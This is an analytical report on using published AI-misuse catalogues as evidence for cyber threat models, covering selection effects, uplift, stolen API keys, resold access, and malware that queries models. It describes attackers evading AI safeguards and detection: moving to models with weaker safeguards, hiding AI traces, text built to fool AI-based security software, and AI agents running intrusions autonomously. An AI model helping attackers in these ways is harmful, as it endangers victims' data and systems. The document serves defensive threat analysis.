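# Catalogued attempts to use AI in cyberattacks as evidence for threat modelling

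## What are catalogues of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and what could a threat model take from them?

A misuse catalogue is a collection of recorded attempts to use AI for harm, in this case for cyberattacks. Most of the records come from companies that run AI models, because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI began publishing reports of such attempts in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic followed. People who plan defences would like to use the records as evidence for a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack, how they might do it, how likely the attack is and what harm it could cause. The records are incomplete evidence, because a company that bans an account often sees the requests and the model's replies but little of the attack itself.

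One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) illustrates what a record contains. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Chinese and wanted help with phishing and with programming, including work on malicious software. Phishing emails pose as messages from a trustworthy sender so that the reader opens a file or gives up a password. The operators asked for short, polite messages in Chinese, English and Japanese, written as if by academics or people in industry, and then asked for changes to the tone and regional vocabulary. Their targets were Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organisations linked to critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described groups whose activity overlapped with this, and at least one email address behind a ChatGPT account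 had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI judged the operators competent but unsophisticated. They polished their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI thought the model sped up their existing work but gave them no new means of attack.

A defender at one of those universities would also want to know whether anyone opened the emails, whether the group would have sent fewer or worse emails without ChatGPT, and how many other groups do the same thing through a model whose owner publishes nothing. The operators had also looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead.

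### Actors, phases and techniques

The catalogues are a form of threat intelligence, which is evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets that analysts gather to guide defence. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a well-resourced, usually state-backed threat actor that pursues chosen targets over a long time. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) uses "APT" only for government-backed hacking, whether for espionage or destruction.

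Analysts give these groups labels, such as APT42 for one Iranian group, and firms often use different labels for the same activity. Tying an AI account to a labelled group takes judgement. OpenAI's report describes a second cluster of accounts whose operators wrote in Korean. Their working hours and themes also fitted what the security community knows of North Korean groups, but OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts on its own authority.

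Analysts commonly describe a cyberattack as an attack chain, the sequence of phases from first research to final theft or damage. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) adopt this version because it helps defenders find where they could interrupt an attack.

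MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base, is a finer scheme. It gives standard names to attackers' tactics (their goals) and techniques (how they pursue those goals). Each technique has a fixed identifier, such as T1566 for phishing. A suffix marks a more specific form of a technique, so T1587 covers developing capabilities in general and T1587.001 covers developing malware.

Suppose a thief wants a company's customer files. The two schemes would divide the theft as follows.

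| Phase of the attack chain | What the thief does | Tactic and technique in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds out which employees handle customer records | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponisation | Prepares a false sign-in page and a remote-control program | Resource Development: Develop Capabilities (T1587) |
| Delivery | Emails one employee a link to the page | Initial Access: Phishing (T1566) |
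| Exploitation | Signs in with the password that the employee typed | Initial Access: Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| Installation | Leaves the program on the company's system | Persistence |
| Command and control | Sends the program instructions from outside | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Looks for further accounts, collects the files and sends them out | Discovery: Account Discovery (T1087); Collection: Data from Local System (T1005); Exfiltration: Automated Exfiltration (T1020) |

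The attack chain is easier to reason with because the thief has to get through the phases roughly in order, and the company can stop the theft at any of them. ATT&CK is better for counting because it separates goals that the chain groups together at the end, and its identifiers let two firms that share no data record the same behaviour in the same way.

The firms do not always code their cases in ATT&CK. OpenAI sorts its cases into separate categories made for AI misuse and lists them without ATT&CK identifiers, so anyone who wanted to combine its cases with others coded in ATT&CK would have to recode OpenAI's. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis from Anthropic (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), points out that ATT&CK also lacks an identifier for an AI agent that runs many phases of an attack by itself.

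### What a threat model needs

The catalogues bear most directly on methods, one of the four parts of a threat model alongside actors, likelihood and harm. In January 2025 Google matched requests from government-backed groups to every phase of the attack chain, from research on target organisations to the handling of stolen email. Given this range, a threat model could not assume that attackers want AI mainly for writing phishing messages.

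The records also provide some evidence about who the attackers are, as far as attribution allows. The cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) involve suspected state groups, criminals seeking money and individuals with political motives. These cases are enough to show that a threat model should include all three kinds of actor, but not in what proportions.

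Likelihood is harder to estimate from a catalogue. An estimate requires the number of attempts over a known period and some idea of the population they came from, but the number in a catalogue also depends on who was watching and how easy each attempt was to notice.

As for harm, OpenAI says of one of its cases that it cannot verify what happened off its platform. Anthropic could sometimes follow events further. In a Russian espionage case, it identified more than 20 organisations that the actor had targeted and found that one part of the operation had taken mail from at least eight. This is probably because the AI use in this case was agentic, meaning that the AI carried out steps itself through tools. When a company's model runs part of an intrusion, the company's own logs record more of what happened.

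All four parts depend on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms. Capability uplift improves attackers' skills, so that more actors can mount sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks. If AI lets a lone criminal do what once took a trained team, the modeller has to add an actor to the threat model. If it lets an existing team send ten times as many phishing emails, the list of actors stays the same but the expected number of attacks rises.

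If the Chinese-language operators in OpenAI's report gained any uplift from AI, it seems to have been in throughput. Anthropic's September 2026 report makes a stronger claim. It describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several separate criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. It defines uplift as the harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. A catalogue records only what was done with AI, so the harm that would have been done without it always has to be estimated.

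### How the catalogues differ

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish selected cases, each a short narrative about one actor or cluster. OpenAI describes its cyber cases under fixed headings for the actor, the behaviour, the model's output and the impact. Its October 2025 report contains three cyber cases, alongside cases of scams, surveillance and propaganda. By then, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds.

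Case reports are the best source for how an operation fitted together, but the worst for how common such operations are. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Even a detailed case may cover only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use different models at different stages, in which case no single developer sees the whole operation.

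Google's report of January 2025 started with groups that its analysts already knew. The Google Threat Intelligence Group uses technical signals to track government-backed attackers and their infrastructure, and it matched those signals against activity on Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Analysts, with some help from a language model, then examined the prompts that the known groups had written. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget, a trade news site, that the research took place during 2024.

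This method allows comparisons that a handful of selected cases cannot support. Google found that APT groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, that Iranian and Chinese groups used it most, and that APT42 alone accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian groups' use. Russian groups used Gemini little. They may have made little use of AI or preferred other models, and Google cannot tell which from Gemini's logs. The method also misses groups that Google does not track.

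The findings also go out of date. For example, in January 2025 Google saw gains in productivity but no new capabilities, and by November Google (2025) was reporting malware in live operations that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The reports now draw on more sources as well. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Gemini, Google's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at victims' request. The November 2026 edition also covers AI tools from other companies. Google holds far more records than it describes in public, and Rodriguez and colleagues worked from more than 12,000 of them.

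A coded set replaces the narrative of each case with categories that can be counted. Guru and colleagues took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, summarised what each had done, and matched those actions to ATT&CK techniques. The resulting table lists the technique identifiers for each account, so readers can count how many accounts sought help with, say, phishing or account discovery. These counts cover only the banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to code.

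Before the companies published much, researchers had to rely on the press. For *Generative AI Misuse*, a study from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected reports from January 2023 to March 2024 using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, along with a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases covering all kinds of misuse. Two of the researchers reviewed each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

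The taxonomy divides misuse into exploiting what generative AI can do and compromising AI systems. Five of the ten exploitation tactics involve realistic depictions of people, such as impersonating a real person or inventing a false one. Three involve forging or copying documents, works and brands. The other two are using AI to produce and spread material in bulk and using it to tailor material to a target. Compromise includes attacks such as corrupting a model's training data or extracting the model itself. Nearly nine in ten of the cases were exploitation, and most of the attacks on AI systems were researchers' demonstrations. The catalogues discussed below also concern people who use AI as a tool against others.

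Marchal and colleagues also matched each tactic to the goal behind it. Of 249 such entries, 66 aimed to manipulate opinion and three (1.2%) aimed at cyberattacks. That 1.2% is not a reliable estimate of the share of cyberattacks in AI misuse, because some misuse is much easier to discover. A faked recording of a politician is made to be noticed, and a journalist can write about it the same day, while a hacker who uses AI to disguise malicious code leaves nothing for the press to find. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert attacks may be underrepresented, partly because companies may keep them private. They asked for a shared, anonymised source of data like the one the aviation industry has for safety incidents. The companies' own catalogues have since filled part of the gap, though each company still decides what to release.

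### Attempts and laboratory tests

Much of what the public hears about AI and hacking comes instead from tests that developers and government institutes run on models before and after release. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model tries to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A knowledge benchmark is a set of questions, and a cyber range is a larger simulated network with more realistic defences. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with AI, and the testers measure how much better they do than they would without it.

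In a test of this kind, unlike in a catalogue, the testers know how many attempts there were, can see which succeeded, and can run the same task again without the AI. They do not learn whether anyone outside the laboratory wants to do the task or would choose AI for it. Google gave this as its reason for publishing in January 2025, saying that much of the discussion rested on theoretical research, which might not match how attackers were using AI in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that defenders cannot work out what to protect from a high score on an exercise alone.

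The two kinds of evidence also concern different models. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public, found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers misuse up to August, contains no cyber case involving a Mythos-class model; the attackers had used older or smaller ones. A catalogue records what people tried with the models they could get, so it is a late indicator for a threat model that has to hold for the next year or two. The tests are a better guide to what attackers may be able to do once they have access to models as strong as Mythos Preview.

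## How does an attempt get into a catalogue, and which attempts never do?

An attempt must meet six conditions to reach a published catalogue. The attacker must use AI, and the model's owner must keep and study records. The owner must then notice the activity, investigate it, learn enough to describe it and decide to publish it. Some kinds of attempt are more likely than others to meet these conditions, and the resulting distortion in the catalogue is called a selection effect.

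The filters affect how many attempts a catalogue contains, as well as the mix of attacker skill, phases in which AI is used and damage done. Nearly every filter lowers the number, but a filter may skew the mix towards either more or less dangerous attempts. A catalogue can therefore understate how many attackers use AI while exaggerating how dangerous the typical one is.

### The six filters

Suppose the thief from the earlier example writes the phishing email without AI and steals the company's customer files with ordinary hacking tools. No AI developer will have a record of the theft. The catalogues leave out all such attacks, so they cannot show what share of cyberattacks involves AI. Anyone who treats them as a sample of cyberattacks in general will overstate AI's role.

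If the thief does use AI, the choice of model determines which company could see the requests. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was only one part of the AI world and welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic because they gave a fuller picture. Even together, the three companies' reports leave out attempts made with models from developers that publish nothing. Each catalogue therefore understates the number of attempts. The effect on the mix of attempts is unknown because nobody can compare the published records with those that other developers keep private or never make.

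Next, the company has to notice the attempt. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity lies in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or changing some code, which could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. An attacker who asks once and leaves is likely to escape notice, and so is a careful one. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes an Iranian group, MUDDYCOAST, that revealed the addresses of its own control servers while asking Gemini for help with code, which made it possible to disrupt more of its campaign. A more careful group would have revealed less, so catalogues probably understate attackers' skill as well as their number. A company can also mistake a security tester or a student for a criminal,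 which adds an attempt to the catalogue that never took place.

Analysts cannot fully investigate every alert, and they presumably start with the ones that look worst. If so, the recorded attempts are more severe than the average attempt. An operation that outside researchers already follow is also more likely to be investigated, because they can report it. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

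An investigated attempt may still leave too little evidence to describe, which is why Guru and colleagues coded only some of the accounts that Anthropic had banned. The thief who wanted one email would probably be left out at this stage, while an attacker who let a model run an intrusion for days would leave plenty of evidence. Sets of coded cases are therefore likely to overstate how many phases of an attack the average attacker uses AI for.

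The last filter is the decision to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse", and they overstate how severe and original ordinary misuse is. A company choosing from its own cases also has its reputation and sales to consider. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and contain too many that involve large, English-speaking AI actors. Clumsy attackers are more likely to be detected, but remarkable ones are more likely to be written about, so it is unknown whether the published cases make attackers look more or less skilled than they are.

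### Where detection starts

Much of Google's evidence starts from groups that its analysts already track. Once the analysts have linked an account to such a group, they can see the account's routine requests as well as the alarming ones. This may partly explain why Google found in May 2026 that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting.

Anthropic's coded accounts came from its investigators and from automated safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. Searching by behaviour can catch people whom nobody was tracking. One of Anthropic's cases, GTG-10007, concerns a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Another concerns a lone French-speaking activist. A search that began with a list of known state groups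 could easily have missed both. But a classifier finds only behaviour that its designers have already judged suspicious, so it misses routine requests, and the resulting records probably make attackers' use of AI look more aggressive than it is.

Investigators can also start from the attack, as Mandiant does. CyberInsider reports that Google's September 2026 edition combined Mandiant's investigations with threat-actor tracking and detections on Google's platforms. Starting from the attack can reveal that attackers used another company's model. In May 2026 Google described criminals who were planning a mass attack and had a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. Its evidence was the program's style, including textbook formatting and a severity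 score that the model had apparently made up.

A more careful criminal would have removed those traces, and Google would have had less reason to suspect AI. Some attackers already try to do this. One scam network that OpenAI banned seems to have stripped its messages of long dashes, which many people had come to treat as a sign of AI writing. Catalogues that depend on such traces understate the use of AI, and will understate it more as attackers learn to remove them.

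### What the totals count

Two catalogues can correctly report very different totals for the same activity if one counts attack sessions and the other counts campaigns or threat actors. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the security firm Pillar Security used honeypots, decoys that record attacks, to observe a campaign against exposed AI systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The researchers attributed them to one campaign with three connected threat actors.

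| Unit | What one unit stands for | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One request to a model | Thousands of repetitive prompts from a single group, APT45 (Google) |
| Attack session | One recorded contact with a decoy | 35,000 in one campaign (Techzine) |
| Instance | One attempt, as the compiler defines it | More than 12,000 (Rodriguez and colleagues) |
| Account | One customer identity at one company | 832 (Guru and colleagues) |
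| Technique observation | One recorded use of a technique | 13,873 across the same 832 accounts (Guru and colleagues) |
| Actor | One person or group | Three in the honeypot campaign (Techzine) |
| Campaign or network | One connected operation, or a set of linked accounts | More than 40 networks, for all kinds of misuse (OpenAI) |

Accounts, actors, campaigns and instances can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. One person can hold several accounts, like the Russian-speaking malware developer OpenAI banned, and many people can share one account through a resale service. The French-speaking activist reported by Anthropic ran one campaign but pursued 42 organisations. Google's 12,000 instances therefore do not mean that it saw 14 times as much misuse as Anthropic, which counted 832 accounts, and neither figure gives the number of attackers.

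The choice of unit also changes percentages. In Guru and colleagues' data, 6.5% of accounts used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network), but lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the technique observations. The first figure is relevant to how many attackers do this, and the second to how much of the recorded activity it makes up.

### Whether the attempt worked

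An attempt can fail because the model refuses to help, or because the attack fails even with the model's help. A catalogue that doesn't record how far each attempt got counts a refused request for malicious software the same as a completed theft.

OpenAI's case reports contain more about what the model did than about what happened to the victims. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests. For example, the Russian-speaking developer asked directly for a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types, and did not get one. The developer did get help with code that also had legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks this code probably went into malicious software, but could not check.

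Anthropic could report on the victims in several of its cases. The French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, but then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. A single actor's record can therefore contain both successes and failures. Guru and colleagues do not separate refused, failed and successful attempts, so their counts measure what attackers sought help with and cannot be used as counts of harm.

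Some attempts end before there is a victim. In the mass-attack case, Google worked with the maker of the flawed software and thinks its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. The case is good evidence of what the criminals could build and intended to do, but it doesn't help estimate damage.

Counting refused requests as attacks overstates harm, but leaving them out is also misleading because the operation may go ahead anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. This was propaganda, not a cyberattack, but it shows why threat modellers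 can't assume that a refusal prevented an attack.

### How far selection can move a percentage

The distortion in a percentage can be worked out if one knows how much likelier some attackers are to enter the catalogue. Suppose that a share p of all attackers behave in some way X, such as letting an AI agent run their attacks, and that a company records these attackers r times as often as the rest. Then:

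recorded share of X = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If 200 of 1,000 attackers do X, p is 20%. If the company records one in ten of the other 800, it has 80 of them. With r = 3, it records three in ten of the 200, or 60. The catalogue then holds 140 attackers, of whom 60, or 43%, do X, so a reader would think X is more than twice as common as it is. If attackers who do X were harder to catch, with r at one third, they would make up only about 8% of the catalogue.

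The effects of successive filters multiply. If X makes an attempt one and a half times as likely to be detected, and then makes analysts twice as likely to have enough detail to code it, r is 3 after those two filters.

The formula can also be inverted to calculate the true share from the recorded share s, which gives s / (s + r(1 − s)). Nobody knows r, because nobody has counted the attackers who escaped notice, but a modeller can try a range of values. If r is between one third and three, a recorded share of 43% is compatible with a true share between 20% and 69%.

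If r stays the same, a rising recorded share means a rising true share, so trends are more reliable than levels. But companies keep changing how they detect misuse. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the growing share of riskier accounts in their data. Anthropic is also expanding its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high-risk accounts. This will probably raise r for those techniques, so the next count could include more of them even if attackers change nothing.

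### Open-weight models and rival providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The developer has no log of such use, so the evidence for it is indirect. The user who reported on the Takaichi campaign also described teams that had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on local systems, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Google had better evidence in November 2025, when it described malware used by APT28, a Russian government-backed group. The malware sent its queries to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, so they would not have appeared in Gemini's logs.

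Attackers can also run a model on a victim's machines. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that China-linked hackers did this in cloud systems they had broken into. This gave them free computing power and reduced outside monitoring.

It is unclear how common such use is. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites an earlier investigation that examined 212 cases of malicious AI services and identified eight underlying models. Those figures describe what criminals could buy, but not how many attacks the services supported.

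Analysts also can't always trust a service's claim about which model it runs on. Google reported in February 2026 that underground services such as Xanthorox claimed to be independent models but relied in part on commercial ones. Some customers who thought they had left the big providers will therefore have appeared in those providers' logs, under the service's accounts. The same can happen to customers with no criminal intent. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days. An attacker who chose Moonshot's model, Kimi, to stay out of American records could have ended up in them anyway.

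The catalogues must understate the number of attempts, because much use of open-weight models leaves no record with any provider. It is harder to tell how this skews the mix of attackers they record. Attackers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to run their own model, so the catalogues would miss some of the most capable ones. But running a large model takes hardware and skill, and an ambitious attacker may prefer a stronger commercial model and accept the risk of discovery.

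### Split work and unseen steps

When an attacker splits an operation between several companies' models, each part may look harmless, so no company records it. Alternatively, more than one company may record the same attacker. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z". OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published a detailed report. Until then, anyone combining the two companies' cases would have counted two actors and underestimated the reach of the one behind both.

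The parts of an attack that involve no AI company are even harder to recover. The security firm Trellix had described a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, and the Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned had links to it. OpenAI found no evidence that the operators had used its models to make the campaign's malware, though they might have used the models while preparing it.

When a company cannot see what happened, it may have to rely on what the attackers typed. OpenAI estimated from scammers' own messages that one network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but said it could not verify this. Anthropic likewise reports, only as a claim, that criminals who had broken into an energy company could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. Companies miss damage done in steps they cannot see, but attackers may exaggerate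 their success to impress a superior or frighten a victim, so it is unknown whether the reported harm is too low or too high overall.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer to the AI company. Anyone who steals the key can use the model in the customer's name. Anthropic lists three benefits to the attacker: the attacker can sell the key, someone else pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. Anthropic stresses that in all its cases the keys came from customers' systems and that nobody broke into Anthropic's own systems.

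The French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's requests were mixed with the key owners' ordinary traffic. Several criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money for it, also moved their work to victims' keys. One used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain.

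GTG-50020, a criminal who had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, shows that attackers may seek AI access for its own sake. The criminal took keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor, then immediately switched to those keys to attack the vendor and unrelated targets. A later campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

Stolen access also passes through resellers. GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, offered cheap access to Claude. The group sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their Anthropic login details, and sold those details to other resellers. A buyer who believed he was using Claude would leave no record at Anthropic, and a buyer who later used a stolen login would appear in Anthropic's records as the login's owner. Google has seen related services that pool accounts from several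 developers, and warns that they could hide individual users' patterns from safety monitoring.

Because of these practices, the number of accounts can overstate the number of attackers, as when one attacker uses ten stolen keys, or understate it, as when ten attackers share one reseller. A company that judges an account by its history may also miss a thief's short burst of abuse, because most of the account's traffic is legitimate. Anthropic's cases show that investigators can find attackers who use stolen keys, but not what share they find. On balance, the catalogues probably understate the number of attempts made this way.

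Market evidence suggests that the theft of paid access to AI models, commonly called LLMjacking, is not rare. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises Google's September 2026 findings that demand for compromised AI accounts was growing and that marketplace prices had more than doubled during 2026. But prices are a weak guide to the number of attackers, because they would also rise if companies got better at shutting down stolen accounts.

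### Bans, displacement and copying

Banning an account may not stop the activity behind it. The best-documented example is not a cyberattack but an effort to copy Claude's abilities to train rival models. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Cyberattackers also prepare for bans. Google saw a China-linked group, UNC6201, try to use a tool that automates opening and cancelling premium AI accounts. If a banned attacker returns to the same company, the number of recorded accounts grows without any new attacker. If the attacker moves to a company that publishes nothing, recorded misuse falls although actual misuse has not.

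Stronger safeguards can move people to other models in the same way. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, made little progress against its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable between December 2025 and August 2026. The safeguards may well have prevented it, but some attackers may have gone elsewhere, and a threat modeller cannot tell how many from the absence of cases on one model.

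Publishing security reports can change what later catalogues contain. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues tested whether a security report could help someone imitate the malware it describes. They gave an AI coding tool Trend Micro's published analysis of malware from an espionage group called Earth Alux and had it write programs with similar features. The programs resembled the original as far as the analysis had described it, but an expert would still have had to finish them. Attackers do read such reports; leaked messages from the criminal group Conti contain several discussions of them. Flores and colleagues nevertheless conclude that publication helps defenders much more than attackers.

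Copying also makes it easier to blame the wrong group. An analyst could credit Earth Alux with a copyist's work if they matched attacks only by technique or by indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an address or a file hash that let others look for the same attack. The catalogue would then overstate the activity of a known group and omit a new attacker. Flores and colleagues think analysts can still tell the two apart if they also consider the attackers' infrastructure, victims and aims.

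Methods are spreading, though it is less clear how. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state group had AI carry out attacks largely on its own, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Some of those attackers had adopted public software that offers much of the same functionality. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also concerns intrusions with such ready-made tools. Attackers may have learned from the published case, from the tools or from each other, and the catalogues lack the evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

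## What have the published case reports shown about how attackers use AI?

In the case reports published between February 2024 and November 2026, attackers went from asking a chatbot for help with single tasks to letting AI agents carry out most of an intrusion. The older uses continue, and in May 2026 research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses in Google's records.

The first published case reports were Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), released on the same day. The most detailed account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The table lists the main reports, with the evidence behind each and its publisher's judgement.

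| Published | Publisher | Evidence | Publisher's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Five state-linked groups | No "particularly novel or unique" techniques; models offer "limited, incremental capabilities" |
| January 2025 | Google | Known state groups' use of Gemini during 2024 | Productivity gains, no new capabilities |
| November 2025 | Google | Malware samples, Gemini activity and criminal forums | A new phase, with AI-enabled malware in live operations |
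| November 2025 | Anthropic | One campaign, detected in September 2025 | First documented large-scale attack carried out mostly without human intervention |
| February 2026 | Google | Activity in the last quarter of 2025 | No breakthrough capabilities among state-backed or propaganda groups |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Selected cases | Attackers combine AI with ordinary tools |
| May 2026 | Google | Gemini activity, Mandiant's investigations and Google's research | A move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use |
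| September 2026 | Google | Gemini and other companies' AI tools | The most advanced attackers are starting to use agents |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Selected cases up to August 2026 | Largely autonomous attacks in every class of attacker it investigated |
| November 2026 | Google | Gemini and other companies' AI tools | Agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold" |

### Help with familiar tasks

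In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, about half of them state-backed. Its analysts started from infrastructure they already associated with such groups and shared their findings with OpenAI, which closed the groups' accounts.

Two of the five groups in the joint disclosure were Chinese, and the others were Iranian, North Korean and Russian. All five wanted help with scripts (short programs that automate a task). Their other requests mostly followed the work they already did. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that poses as universities and other institutions to get experts' views on North Korea, asked for help finding such experts and drafting phishing emails. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, had a model write an email meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group that other firms call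 APT28, asked about satellites and radar, perhaps for the war in Ukraine. Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, used the model much like a search engine. When the group asked for code that might have been malicious, the model refused.

Microsoft found no significant attack that used the models, and said it was publishing the cases to expose "early-stage, incremental moves". It chose the five groups as the best illustrations of techniques that the industry should track, so they are not evidence of how common any technique was. OpenAI based its judgement of "limited, incremental capabilities" partly on earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do with public tools that used no AI. That judgement was therefore as much about GPT-4 as about the attackers, and cannot be assumed to hold for stronger models.

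Google's study of Gemini, published eleven months later, covered many more groups. More than 20 were Chinese, more than ten Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. The Iranian groups nevertheless used Gemini the most, so the number of groups from a country is a poor guide to how much they use AI. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work, although many were about what to do after breaking into a network.

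The North Korean groups also asked for cover letters, average salaries and job advice. Google thinks this was probably part of a scheme to place workers at Western companies under false names and send their wages to the North Korean government. An attack chain has no phase for job applications, so a threat model built only from those phases would leave this use out.

A prompt shows what a group wanted to know, but not whether an attack followed. In late 2025 Google got better at connecting prompts to attacks. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details, and shortly afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that the AI research fed into an attack. Another group, Temp.HEX, collected information on people in Pakistan and soon included similar targets in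 a campaign. The evidence in this case is weaker, because Google did not see the group attack the same people it had researched.

### Malware that queries a model

Ordinary malware carries its instructions inside it, where security software can recognise them. Some newer malware instead sends a request to an AI model while running on the victim's machine, then runs the commands or code it gets back. These can differ each time, which leaves less fixed code to recognise. But the malware stops working properly if it can't reach the model, for instance because the provider has closed the account it uses.

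In November 2025 Google listed five malicious programs with new AI features. Two, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, were experiments. PROMPTFLUX was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its own code, but that function was switched off, and the program could not yet compromise a victim's device. PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attackers had used the other three in real operations, but the AI feature of one, FRUITSHELL, was text meant to mislead security software that relies on AI.

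That leaves two programs that used a model during real attacks. APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine to collect documents and information about victims' computers. QUIETVAULT stole software developers' access tokens, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. Google's report describes attackers as "deploying" AI-enabled malware, while a summary Google (2025) published the same day describes them as "experimenting". Each description fits some of the programs listed. Two programs are enough to justify including the method in a threat model, but not to treat it as normal.

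PROMPTSTEAL also helps explain why Google had seen so little Russian activity on Gemini. In January 2025, Google suggested that Russian groups might be avoiding Western platforms where someone could monitor them, running models themselves, or using a different Western model. APT28 had used OpenAI's models before February 2024, and by June 2025 its malware was sending requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through Hugging Face. At least one Russian group was therefore using AI before and after the period Google studied, but through other companies.

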